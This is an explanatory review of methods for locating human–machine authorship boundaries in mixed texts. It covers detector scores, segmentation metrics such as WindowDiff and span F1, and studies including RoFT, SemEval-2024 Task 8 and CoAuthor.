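# Locating the Boundaries Between Human and Machine Writing in Mixed and Revised Texts

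## What does it mean to find a boundary in a mixed text?

A mixed text is a document that contains both words a person wrote and words a language model produced. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Boundary detection is the task of finding the positions, called boundaries, where authorship changes from human to machine or back. The text between one boundary and the next is a segment. Researchers took the scores used in boundary detection from earlier work on detecting machine text, which assigns one label to a whole document. They took part of their method of evaluating results from research on finding where an article changes topic.

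Teachers, editors and publishers have the most obvious use for such results. Yin and Wang note in *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) that Nature, Science, Elsevier and Springer Nature have issued guidance that stresses disclosure of machine help, and an editor who wants to check a disclosure has to know which passages it concerns. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, give the example of a technical report whose author drafts the core sections and has a model describe the tables and figures. Labeling the whole report "human" or "machine" would be wrong about part of it. A teacher has a similar problem with a student who wrote an essay and had a model finish the last page. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM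 Coauthored Text*, add legal and compliance documents to these examples and mention a more practical use in fact-checking. Models sometimes invent facts, so a fact-checker can start with the sentences that came from a model.

### Tokens and detector scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At every position in a text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before that position. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detecting machine text with the help of proprietary models, gives an example in which the probabilities after the single word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the rest going to other tokens. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next position.

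The same calculation works on finished text from any source. A model can compute the probability of each token in the text. Machine text tends to get higher probabilities than human text. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attribute this to training, since a model learns from many people's writing and reproduces their collective habits, while a single person chooses words to fit a meaning and a situation. The usual ways of generating text strengthen the effect. Top-k sampling, for instance, restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens.

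Raw probability has a weakness as a detector, because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. Almost anyone who has written "the United States of" will write "America" next. The Fast-DetectGPT score corrects for this by comparing each token with what one would expect at the same position. In the form that Li and colleagues use, the score of a passage of *n* tokens is

S = (1/n) · Σₜ [ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − E log p(x′ₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

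Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is its probability under a scoring model, given the tokens before it. E is the average over tokens x′ₜ drawn at that position from the scoring model or a different one. The first term measures how probable the actual token was, and the second measures how probable a typical draw would have been.

In the "President" example, suppose that the remaining probability of 0.28 is split among 28 other tokens with 0.01 each. The expected log-probability is then about −2.24 (in natural logarithms). "Joe" has a log-probability of −0.99, so it contributes +1.25 to the sum. "Donald" contributes almost nothing, and one of the rare tokens contributes −2.36. Where only one token is possible, such as "America" above, the log-probability and its expected value are both close to zero, so the token hardly affects the sum, as intended.

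The correction makes detection more accurate. Bao and colleagues tested it on news, encyclopedia and story passages from five openly available models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average log-probability alone reached 0.87, and the expected-value term alone reached 0.50. The Fast-DetectGPT score, which essentially combines the two, reached 0.99. It reached 0.91 on text from GPT-4, where the researchers could not see the model's probabilities and used other models instead. All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the results help explain the formula but are weak evidence of how well it works on the latest models.

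The original version divides the summed difference by the standard deviation of the alternatives, while the later version described above divides it by the number of tokens. On the original scale, machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages around 0. The absolute scores vary with the models and the generation settings, and a detector relies on the gap between machine and human scores.

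For a single token that gap is nearly useless. Lu and colleagues scored individual tokens in stories where a small model had repeatedly continued a human opening, and the scores separated human from machine tokens with an accuracy of only 0.60 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Averaging each token's score with those of its neighbours, 15 tokens in all, raised this to 0.83. The reason is ordinary statistics. Li and colleagues approximate the variance of the averaged score as

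Var(S) ≈ (1/n²) · Σₜ vₜ

where vₜ is the variance of the log-probability of the possible tokens at position t. If all positions vary about equally, with variance v, the sum is n·v and the whole expression comes to v/n. The typical size of the error is the square root of that. A passage of 250 tokens therefore has one fifth of the noise of a ten-token sentence, while the expected gap between human and machine text stays where it was.

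Finding a boundary requires choosing how much text to score at a time. Short units allow an exact position, but their scores are noisy, and a boundary beside short sentences is harder to place than one beside long sentences. Longer units have steadier scores but are more likely to span a boundary, in which case the score averages the writing of two authors. At the extreme, the whole document is scored as one unit. If one-fifth of it is machine text, its score moves only about a fifth of the way from the human level to the machine level, so the document may be classified as human even though every machine passage in it would stand out if scored alone.

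### Four ways of mixing

Texts become mixed in different ways, and some of these leave no boundary to find.

In the simplest case, a person writes the opening, a model writes the rest, and the text has exactly one boundary. Researchers can easily make many such texts by cutting off human documents and prompting a model to complete them. They know where each boundary is because they made the cut. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* by keeping the first third of each text.

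Machine passages can also appear inside human text, as when a writer asks a model for a paragraph of background, pastes it in and keeps writing. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) represent the sequence of human (H) and machine (M) passages as a string of letters, so HM has one boundary, HMH has two and HMHM has three. One collection of student essays that they reuse contains six such sequences, none with more than three boundaries. They made other texts by replacing random sentences in a human document with generated ones, which can put a boundary after nearly every sentence.

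In AI-edited text, a person writes a draft and a machine changes it, sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues had models correct spelling and swap individual words in one set of texts, and restructure whole sentences in another. In a third set, the model extracted the main points of the human text and rewrote it from scratch.

In the reverse case, a model writes a draft and a person then revises it. For the same dataset, eight people with excellent English revised machine texts to make them read more naturally, again changing words in one set and sentences in another.

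Continuation and insertion produce true boundaries, because each segment of the finished text was written entirely by one author. Editing and revision do so only sometimes. If the reviser of a machine draft adds three sentences, those sentences form a human segment with a boundary at each end. If the reviser replaces "significant" with "large", the human segment is one word long and appears only when the text is labeled word by word rather than sentence by sentence. If the reviser recasts a sentence but keeps half its words, researchers disagree about whose sentence it is. A deletion leaves no human words to label, though it may change the text more than any other edit.

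Under the definition Zhang and colleagues adopted, a text is mixed if it results from a machine operation on a human text or a human operation on a machine text. This defines mixing by the document's history and doesn't mention positions. Teams in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), a competition in authorship analysis, likewise only had to classify documents by their history. The six classes were four kinds of mixing, fully human text, and machine text disguised to look human. Of the 288,918 training documents, 1,368 were machine drafts that a person had edited, fewer than one in 200. The task was hard even though it didn't require locating boundaries. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report that the best of 21 systems reached an F1 of 0.65 and the baseline 0.48, where F1 runs from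 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses.

### The task stated formally

For texts that do have boundaries, the task has a compact statement. Cut the document into N units in reading order. The units may be tokens, words or sentences. Give each unit t one label cₜ, which is 0 if a person wrote the unit and 1 if a machine did. The boundaries are the positions where neighbouring labels differ:

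B = { t : 1 ≤ t < N and cₜ ≠ cₜ₊₁ }

The number of boundaries, K, is the size of this set and may be zero. A program must work out both K and the positions from the text alone.

Not knowing K, the number of boundaries, makes the problem much larger. A ten-sentence document has nine gaps where a boundary could fall, so there are nine possible answers if it has exactly one boundary and 2⁹, or 512, if it can have any number of them. For fifty sentences, the figures are 49 and more than 500 trillion.

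Labels and boundaries carry almost the same information. The labels determine the boundaries, and the boundaries determine the labels once the first segment's label is known, because human and machine segments alternate. The obvious method is to score each unit separately and label it machine text if the score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues object that the right threshold is hard to know in advance and that the method ignores evidence in neighbouring units. It can also turn a small labelling error into a larger boundary error, since one wrong label in the middle of a long segment creates two false boundaries.

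The statement also assumes that every unit has a single author. This is nearly always harmless when the units are tokens, but it fails for any sentence in which authorship changes partway through, and that may be almost every sentence in a thoroughly revised machine draft.

### Scoring an answer

One way to score a program is to count exact matches, measuring precision (the share of its boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of true boundaries that it finds). Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, objected to this in their work on topic changes. A program that places every boundary one sentence too late scores zero on both measures, as does one that places boundaries at random and matches none, although the first is far more useful for most purposes.

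Their remedy, WindowDiff, slides a window along the text and compares the number of true boundaries inside the window with the number of predicted ones. With N sentences and a window of k,

WindowDiff = (1 / (N − k)) · (number of windows i, from 1 to N − k, in which rᵢ ≠ aᵢ)

where rᵢ is the true number of boundaries between sentence i and sentence i + k, and aᵢ is the predicted number. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

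For example, a ten-sentence text might have true boundaries after sentences 3 and 6, while a program places them after sentences 4 and 6. With a window of 2, there are eight windows, and each runs from one sentence to the sentence two places later, so it covers two gaps between sentences.

| Window (sentences) | True boundaries | Predicted boundaries | Same number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
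| 2 to 4 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 to 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 7 to 9 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Two of the eight windows disagree, so WindowDiff is 0.25. But only one of the two boundaries is exactly right, so precision and recall would both be 0.5.

How lightly WindowDiff penalizes a near miss, compared with a missed boundary, depends on the window size. If the program had missed the first boundary entirely, two windows would still have disagreed and the score would still have been 0.25. A common rule, taken from an older measure, sets the window to half the average length of a true segment, which is roughly 2 here. In a long document with segments of 20 sentences, the window would be 10. A boundary placed one sentence off would still make two windows disagree, but a missed boundary would make ten disagree.

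The score is also hard to interpret on its own. In a document with one boundary near the middle, the average segment is half the document and the window is a quarter of it, so a program that predicts no boundary scores about one third. That can look respectable beside real results. When Li and colleagues tested methods on stories with one boundary each, a method that looks for changes of topic scored 0.31 without placing a boundary in any of them, while the best methods scored 0.28.

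Count error reveals this. It is the true number of boundaries minus the predicted number, so it is positive when a program finds too few and negative when it finds too many. The topic method had an average count error of exactly 1. A program that classified sentences one by one had a count error of −12.49 on the same stories, so it reported about thirteen boundaries where there was one. But count error ignores position, and errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged over documents, so it needs to be read alongside WindowDiff. On a set of encyclopedia passages, a voting method had an average count error of 0.00 but a WindowDiff of 0.29, the same WindowDiff as the topic method, which found no boundaries there either.

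Both of them concern boundaries, but an editor may care more about the passages, which span F1 evaluates. Teja and colleagues define a span as the longest possible unbroken run of units with the machine label. To compare a predicted span with a true one, they divide the number of tokens the spans share by the number of tokens in at least one of them. The spans match if this overlap reaches a chosen threshold. Precision, P, is the share of predicted spans that match, and recall, R, is the share of true spans that match. Span F1 is 2PR / (P + R).

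In the ten-sentence example, suppose the machine wrote sentences 4 to 6 and the program marked only 5 and 6. Counting in sentences for simplicity, the overlap is two out of three, or 0.67. The spans match at a threshold of 0.5, which gives a span F1 of 1, but not at 0.7, which gives a span F1 of 0. Nine of the ten sentences have the right label in both cases. A span F1 is therefore hard to interpret without its matching rule.

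On real data, token and span scores can differ widely. The gap was modest for Yin and Wang's system, which reached an ordinary F1 of 0.80 for machine text and a span F1 of 0.74 on scientific texts that models had polished, paraphrased or rewritten. The best system in Teja and colleagues, on a collection that included deliberately disturbed text, labelled 98% of tokens correctly. Yet at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.3, it matched only 46% of the true machine spans, and 41% of its predicted spans matched a true one, for a span F1 of about 0.43. Stray labels can cause such a gap. One wrong token in the middle of a hundred-token machine passage leaves 99 of the labels correct but splits the passage into two predicted spans, each covering only about half of the true one. A high score at one level does not guarantee a high score at another, so *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation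 Benchmark* (2026) reports results separately for documents, sentences, tokens and spans.

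## How well can readers and programs find a single boundary?

Researchers began in 2020 with the simplest case, a human opening followed by a machine continuation, because it matched how people then used language models. Most of the experiments described here predate 2025 and used text from models released in 2023 or earlier, so their scores reflect performance on older models' text. The kinds of mistakes readers and programs made are more likely than the scores to carry over to newer models.

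### A guessing game for readers

*RoFT* ("Real or Fake Text"; Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) turned the task into a game on a public website. Each passage has ten sentences. The player sees the first one, which a person always wrote, and then reveals the rest one at a time, deciding after each whether a person or a machine wrote it. When the player chooses "machine", the round ends and the site shows the true boundary. An exact guess earns five points, a guess one sentence late earns four, and so on down to zero. An early guess earns nothing.

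For a pilot, the researchers paid 200 crowd workers to play ten rounds each, using news articles that a model called GROVER had continued. They collected 3,244 guesses and kept 1,848 after removing workers who failed an attention check. Only 15.8% of these guesses were exact, and the average guess came two sentences after the true boundary. The best 5% of workers averaged 3.34 points a round, and the worst 5% averaged 0.35. Scores hardly improved over the ten rounds, but the workers' pay didn't depend on accuracy, so the pilot is weak evidence about whether people can learn the task.

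The main study, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), tested 241 students from a university course on artificial intelligence. Its passages came from news articles, short stories, recipes and presidential speeches. The continuations came mostly from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and from CTRL, a model of similar size. The researchers kept 21,646 of 42,165 guesses. The discarded guesses included long runs of identical answers, because some students had discovered that always choosing the last sentence earned points without any reading. If boundaries are spread evenly over the ten possible positions, this strategy averages 1.5 points a round, compared with 1.3 for random guessing.

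Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When a passage contained machine text, they picked a machine sentence 72.3% of the time, so they guessed too late more often than too early. They averaged 2.08 points a round.

The models' fluency explains only part of the difficulty. As a check, the researchers included some rounds in which the passage jumped to an unrelated news article. Players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on these rounds, which the researchers had expected to be trivial. Some players may have read carelessly. The format could also have contributed, since a player who sees a strange sentence cannot look ahead to see whether the text returns to its subject.

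Players again differed widely in skill. Overall, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while agreement among the top tenth was 0.40. One group received a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour of play and did not improve. The other received credit in proportion to points, along with a detailed guide to the errors that models make, and its scores rose over time. Dugan and colleagues conclude that detection is a skill people can learn. The study can't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the second group had both the guide and the incentive and also played about three times as many rounds per person. The groups' overall averages also differed little (2.13 points against 1.97).

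Errors of meaning were the most reliable clues. Players who said that a sentence was irrelevant, contradicted an earlier one or defied common sense averaged about 2.5 points on those rounds. A recipe might, for example, mix in cream when the ingredients included none. Players who cited bad grammar averaged 1.78, the lowest for any reason. Recipes were easier than news or stories.

Such clues depend on the model making mistakes. Players scored 2.26 points on stories continued by the smallest GPT-2 and 1.65 on those continued by a version about thirteen times larger. In a later round with GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, average scores ranged from 1.41 to 2.03 across genres and settings. Most of these are close to the 1.5 points a player could earn by always choosing the last sentence, if boundaries were again evenly spread. The researchers found no significant difference in scores between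 GPT-3 and the larger GPT-2, and suspected that telling strong models apart would take far more guesses.

Some readers do better against current models than these results would suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), readers who often wrote with language models recognised machine text very accurately without special training. They noticed words and sentence patterns that models favour, as well as tone and a lack of originality. One reader identified an essay by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from a conclusion full of stock phrases such as "testament" and "beacon of hope". Such stylistic habits can remain in text with no factual or logical mistakes. But the finding concerns recognising machine text, and a reader who can do that may still be unable to say at which sentence it begins, since a stock conclusion can reveal that a model wrote the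 end of an essay without showing who wrote the middle.

### Programs on the same passages

Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, tested programs on passages from the game. They kept 8,943 of these and made another 6,940 by having GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, continue the same human-written openings. A program had to identify the first machine-written sentence or indicate that there was none. They compared three main approaches.

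One approach was to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model that represents text as lists of numbers and is often used for classification. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task, here passages labelled with the position of the first machine-written sentence. RoBERTa processes the whole passage at once and can learn any regularity that helps predict the label, including ones unrelated to authorship.

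Another approach used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, the same average used in the first half of the Fast-DetectGPT score, so predictable text has low perplexity. For each sentence, the researchers computed the average log-probability of its tokens and how much the tokens' log-probabilities varied around that average. They trained a simple classifier to find the boundary from these numbers, without changing the model that supplied the probabilities.

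The third approach, a topological one, relied on the shape of the data. RoBERTa represents each token as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the points from a given text may lie close to a surface with far fewer, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional even in a three-dimensional room. Earlier work had found that this "intrinsic dimension" tends to differ between human and machine text. The program estimated it in a window of 100 tokens, moved the window one token at a time, and looked for the boundary in the resulting curve. The researchers chose 100 tokens because the estimate was unstable in smaller windows, but a window that long usually covers several sentences, so it is poorly suited to picking out a single one.

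The table gives the percentage of exact answers. For the last two columns, the researchers trained each program on three topics from the ChatGPT version, then tested it on new passages about those topics and on passages about the fourth. The figures in these columns are averages over the four choices of which topic to leave out of training.

| Method | Original passages | ChatGPT version | Familiar topics | Unseen topic |
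|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 49.6 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Perplexity, from the model Phi-1.5 | 29.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 44.5 |
| Topological, 100-token window | 23.5 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Sentence lengths only | 14.6 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 15.4 |

On the original passages, RoBERTa found the exact boundary about half the time and was within one sentence of it 80% of the time. Human players found the exact boundary 23% of the time on this set, but the comparison is unfair to them because they saw one sentence at a time and lost all their points for guessing early. GPT-4, asked directly for the answer with no training on the task, was right 6% of the time on the original passages, less often than a program that always gives the most common answer (15%). GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its result is not evidence about current models.

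Perplexity worked much better on the ChatGPT version than on the original. Kushnareva and colleagues attribute this to the training data of Phi-1.5, a small model, which included text from GPT-3.5. LLaMA-2-7B, a model five times its size, reached only 41.5% on the same passages. Training on text like the generator's seems to have mattered more here than model size.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by almost half on unseen topics because it had relied heavily on accidental features of the data, while the perplexity classifier kept most of its accuracy. The row for sentence lengths shows one such feature. ChatGPT's sentences differed in length from human ones, so a program that used only the lengths did fairly well on familiar topics but lost this advantage on a new one. RoBERTa did worst on recipes, with 13% accuracy. Many recipes consist of numbered steps, and RoBERTa tended to label the whole recipe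 as machine text. In stories written entirely by a person, it often placed the boundary at the fifth or sixth sentence. Human stories tend to become less predictable at a plot twist and then more predictable again, and the researchers think RoBERTa mistook this second change for the start of machine text. The topological method's accuracy was fairly stable across topics, but it was low even on familiar ones.

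No method did well on generators missing from its training data. When the researchers left out GPT-3, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63% on the familiar generators and 20% on GPT-3. When they left out the smallest GPT-2, it was 46% and 9%. RoBERTa seems to have learned to treat irregular writing as human, so it failed on a weak model whose text contained many errors. With perplexity from Phi-2, a model related to Phi-1.5, accuracy dropped from 36% to 16% on GPT-3. With perplexity from GPT-2, it fell only from 24% to 20%, but it was low to begin with. The human players found the exact boundary in 14% of GPT-3 passages and 23% of passages from the smallest GPT-2, so on the weaker model they beat every program that had not been trained on its text.

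RoBERTa did score about 60% on each of two sets of CTRL passages when the researchers left that set out of the training data. But both sets came from the same model under different settings, and the other set stayed in the training data each time, so this was hardly a test on an unseen generator.

*GigaCheck* (2024) later trained a model on the ChatGPT version of the same passages to mark the machine-written interval in each one instead of choosing among ten positions.

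### Finding the exact word

In RoFT, authorship changes only between sentences. A 2024 competition also allowed changes within a sentence, and programs had to find the exact word where authorship changed. The competition was part of SemEval, an annual series in which teams build programs for the same language problem and the organisers score them on the same hidden data. Thirty teams entered the boundary task, Subtask C, and Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) report the results in *SemEval-2024 Task 8*.

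The texts came from a larger collection that Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) describe in *M4GT-Bench*. They took the openings of academic peer reviews and student essays and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a version of LLaMA-2 continue them. Humans wrote between none and half of the words in each text. Teams trained their programs on 3,649 reviews continued by ChatGPT and could check the programs on another 505. The 11,123 test texts included reviews continued by LLaMA-2 and 4,000 essays, and the organisers did not announce either addition beforehand.

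The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance in words between the predicted and true boundaries:

MAE = (1/n) · Σᵢ | kᵢ − k̂ᵢ |

Here n is the number of texts, kᵢ is the true position in text i, and k̂ᵢ is the predicted one. The training reviews averaged 263 words, with the boundary around word 71, so a program that always placed the boundary at the start of these reviews would have been off by about 71 words. Near misses add little to the error, but a few large misses can dominate it. A program that is exact on nine texts and 160 words off on the tenth has the same error, 16 words, as one that is always 16 words off, though an editor would probably find the first far more useful.

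The organisers' baseline had an error of 21.54 words, and 11 of the 30 teams beat it. The winner, TM-TREK, had an error of 15.68 words, about the length of a sentence. The second-placed team's error was 15.94 words, and the last team's was 87.72.

Qu and Meng (2024) describe the winning system in *TM-TREK at SemEval-2024 Task 8*. They fine-tuned two copies of XLNet, a language model suited to long texts, to label every token as human or machine. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each token, the system combined the two copies' scores to choose a label. It placed the boundary where the labels changed from human to machine.

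If the labels are clean, there is only one such point. When they are not, a program needs a rule for choosing. The baseline's rule was to take the first word labelled as machine text. Suppose that a ten-word text has six human words followed by four machine words, and a program labels it

H H M H H H M M M M

Nine of the ten labels are right, but the first M is at word 3 and the machine text starts at word 7, so the predicted boundary is four words too early. In a long text, a single stray M near the start could put the boundary dozens of words off. A stray H after the boundary would not move it, because the rule ignores everything after the first M. Combining two copies of a model helps because they are less likely to make the same stray error.

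Qu and Meng also tried to make a single model more accurate. Ordinary training weights every token equally, although tokens near the boundary matter most for this task. For another model, Longformer, adding the distance error to the training objective reduced the error from 3.58 to 2.99 words. Adding a layer that processes the sequence in both directions reduced it to 2.73, while a layer meant to learn which labels tend to follow one another raised it to 5.86.

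These errors are far below the official ones because the researchers apparently measured them on the 505 reviews reserved for development, which had the same genre and generator as the training data. The winning pair of XLNet models had an error of 2.22 words on those reviews and seven times that on the official test. The change of material raised the error by more than thirteen words, whereas the choice of layers and training objective changed it by one to three.

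Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they varied the training data for DeBERTa, a model similar to RoBERTa. The table shows its error, measured in words.

| Training texts | Tested on LLaMA-2 reviews | Tested on ChatGPT reviews | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reviews | 14.96 | 2.53 | 19.67 |
| LLaMA-2 reviews | 0.66 | 24.59 | 32.35 |
| Both | 0.57 | 2.63 | 15.55 |

A program trained on one generator's reviews was within three words on that generator but 15 to 25 words off on the other, although the genre was the same. Training on both removed nearly all of this gap, but the error was still about 15 words on the full test set, which included essays and additional generators. That is slightly better than the winning entry, but the program had training data that the competitors did not. The official baseline may have had the same advantage, because its error of 21.54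 is identical to the one Wang and colleagues report for a Longformer trained on both sets of reviews. A Longformer trained on the ChatGPT reviews alone had an error of 25.14. If the official baseline did use the extra data, the teams improved on a baseline trained on the same data as theirs by more than the official ranking suggests.

The same issue affects comparisons with newer work. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) report that their token-labelling system outperformed detectors that need no training, both on these texts and on student essays with several boundaries. They trained it on 18,245 texts from M4GT-Bench, five times as many as the competition allowed. These included reviews continued by LLaMA-2, which the competitors did not see until the test. A lower error could therefore come as easily from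 the wider training data as from a better method. Other recent work has moved from the one-boundary task to different ones. In DAMASHA, for example, Teja and colleagues look for changes of author in either direction.

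## Why does assuming one boundary fail on real documents?

The texts in RoFT and the SemEval competition have at most one boundary because researchers made them that way. To find out how many boundaries a real document has, researchers need a record of someone writing it. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) provides 1,445 such records, from 63 crowd workers who wrote stories and opinion essays with help from GPT-3.

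### Records of people writing with a model

The writers worked in an ordinary text editor, except that pressing the tab key displayed up to five possible next sentences from GPT-3. They could accept one, which the editor added to the end of the text, or dismiss them all and keep typing. They could also edit any of the text at any time, including accepted sentences. The software logged every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and decision about a suggestion, so researchers can trace whether the writer or GPT-3 produced each part of the finished text.

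An average session lasted 11 minutes and produced 418 words, 73% of them the writer's own. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times and accepted one 72% of the time, or eight or nine accepted sentences per session. Each accepted sentence between two of the writer's own adds two boundaries, so a typical text could have about 17 boundaries, not counting any created by edits.

Counts from the finished texts are similar. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) compared several datasets token by token. They reported an average of 20.3 boundaries per text for CoAuthor and 2.75 for a set of school essays in which ChatGPT had filled in missing sentences. The figures that Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023) published with those essays, in *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*, give an average of exactly one fewer,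 1.75, so Dycke and colleagues may have counted segments, which always outnumber boundaries by one. Even if they did, a CoAuthor text would average about 19 boundaries, with segments about 20 words long, or roughly one sentence.

The study's design explains some of this mixing. Lee and colleagues told the writers to collaborate with the model, which offered suggestions one sentence at a time. But Dycke and colleagues found just as much mixing in their own dataset, AITDNA, in which 99 people wrote with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. These participants could ask for a continuation of any length, or select a passage and tell the model how to revise it. The models produced half of the tokens, and the average count was 23.3. These participants also had to use the model, and they worked under laboratory conditions.

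Texts that are mostly machine-written can also have many boundaries. *Product vs. Process* (2025) examined 39 compositions by students learning English as a foreign language. In the median composition, 90% of the text came from a chatbot and the student had added their own words in five places. If each of these places has machine text on both sides, the composition has ten boundaries.

### Segmenting first and classifying second

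Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detection programs on CoAuthor in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*. They labeled each sentence as human, machine, or collaborative, using "collaborative" mainly for machine sentences that the writer had edited.

The method first uses a segmenter to divide the text into runs of sentences that seem to share an author, without deciding who the author is. A classifier then labels every sentence in a run, and the whole run gets the most common label. If the run really has one author, the majority label can correct the classifier's mistakes on single sentences.

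They scored the labels with kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences the program labels correctly, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. A perfect program scores 1. A program that labels every sentence as human would score 0, even though it would probably be right about most sentences in CoAuthor.

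The table shows kappa for DeBERTa-v3, the best of the ten main classifiers overall. The last three columns group the texts by average segment length, in sentences.

| Segments given to the classifier | All texts | Up to 3 | 3 to 6 | Over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| From SegFormer, a topic segmenter | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| From TriBERT, cutting at its top 20% of candidates | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
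| True segments, from the logs | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Nearly half of the texts (47%) were in the group with the shortest segments and averaged 13.7 boundaries. Another 28% were in the middle group and averaged 9.9, and the remaining 25% averaged 4.2. These counts are lower than those of Dycke and colleagues at least partly because they leave out changes within a sentence. The segment lengths are also slightly overstated because the average gives long segments extra weight. For example, a text with a three-sentence segment and a one-sentence segment has an average of 2.5 on this measure instead of 2.

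Over the whole test set, segmentation did worse than labelling each sentence separately. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to missed boundaries. When a segmenter misses a boundary, it puts two authors' sentences into one segment, so any label for that segment is wrong for some of them. This happened in 36% of segments in the short-segment group and 23% in the long-segment group. A false boundary does less harm because it only splits one author's text into smaller segments. But in texts with long segments, SegFormer's segments scored an average of 0.28 across all ten classifiers, compared with 0.26 for separate sentences.

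Missed boundaries are only part of the difficulty. Giving DeBERTa-v3 the true boundaries raised its score from 0.40 to 0.52, which closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining errors. Short segments contain little evidence of style, which fits the rise in score from 0.45 on the shortest true segments to 0.65 on the longest. The writers also picked the suggestions they liked and sometimes edited them, so the machine sentences they kept may resemble human ones more than unselected output would. This second reason is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

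Zeng and colleagues did not run the same programs on simpler texts. The closest comparison is the 2023 study of school essays, which introduced TriBERT. Zeng, Sha and colleagues removed sentences from essays by American pupils and had ChatGPT write replacements, producing 17,136 essays with one, two or three boundaries. TriBERT represents each sentence as a list of numbers and learns to give sentences by the same author similar lists. At each gap between sentences, it averages the lists for a few sentences on either side and measures the distance between the two averages. It then guesses that the boundaries are at the three gaps with the largest distances.

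The score was an F1 based on exactly three guesses:

F1@3 = 2 · (correct guesses) / (3 + true boundaries)

An essay with one boundary can therefore score at most 2/4, or 0.5, even if the program finds that boundary. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the share of true boundaries that the program found.

| True boundaries | Maximum score | TriBERT's best score | Share found | Share found, unseen essay topics |
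|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.486 | 97% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.692 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.752 | 75% | 64% |

Random guessing found between 21% and 26% of the boundaries. Some of the decline in the table comes from the scoring, which allows three guesses even when a text has only one boundary. These figures also can't be compared directly with kappa on CoAuthor, which measures something else on text from a different generator. Still, TriBERT did well when it had three guesses to find one boundary, while on most CoAuthor texts its segments gave worse results than leaving the text unsegmented.

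### What one-boundary texts build in

In the usual one-boundary dataset, the human-written part always comes first. A program can therefore label both segments correctly by finding where the writing changes, without being able to tell human writing from machine writing. It can also learn to label opening sentences as human regardless of their content. In the SemEval texts, people wrote at most half of the words, so "machine" was always the right label for the second half. If a student has a model write the introduction and then continues alone, a program that relies on this order will get every label backwards even if it finds the exact boundary.

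Assuming at most one boundary also removes the need to decide how many changes are real, because a program can score every position and take the highest. This can even correct labelling errors. In the earlier ten-word example, labelled H H M H H H M M M M, the single split that contradicts the fewest labels comes after word 6, which is correct, and the stray M at word 3 disappears. But if the writer had accepted a machine suggestion at word 3, the same rule would delete a true segment.

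Averaging over long stretches of text also works better when there is only one boundary, because most stretches then have only one author. TriBERT did best on one-boundary essays when it averaged four sentences on each side of a gap. It scored 0.486, compared with 0.398 for BERT, an ordinary classifier that labelled sentences one at a time. On three-boundary essays, TriBERT scored 0.514 with the same setting, while BERT scored 0.730. TriBERT did best on those essays with one sentence on each side.

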